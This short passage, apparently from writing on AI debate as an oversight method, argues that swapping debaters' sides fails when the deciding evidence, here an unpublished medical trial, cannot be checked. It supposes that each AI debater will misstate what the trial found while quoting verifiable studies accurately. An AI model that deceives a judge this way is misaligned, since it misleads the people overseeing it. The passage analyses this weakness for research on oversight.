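Swapping sides can't help when neither AI has checkable evidence on the point that decides the question. Suppose a medical claim depends on an unpublished trial that both AIs know about from training but can't produce. The critic and the advocate may each quote ten published studies accurately, and the judge can verify every quotation. But each AI will still say whatever suits it about what the trial found. The judge has only cheap talk to rely on for the deciding point, and the verified quotations may make that harder to notice.
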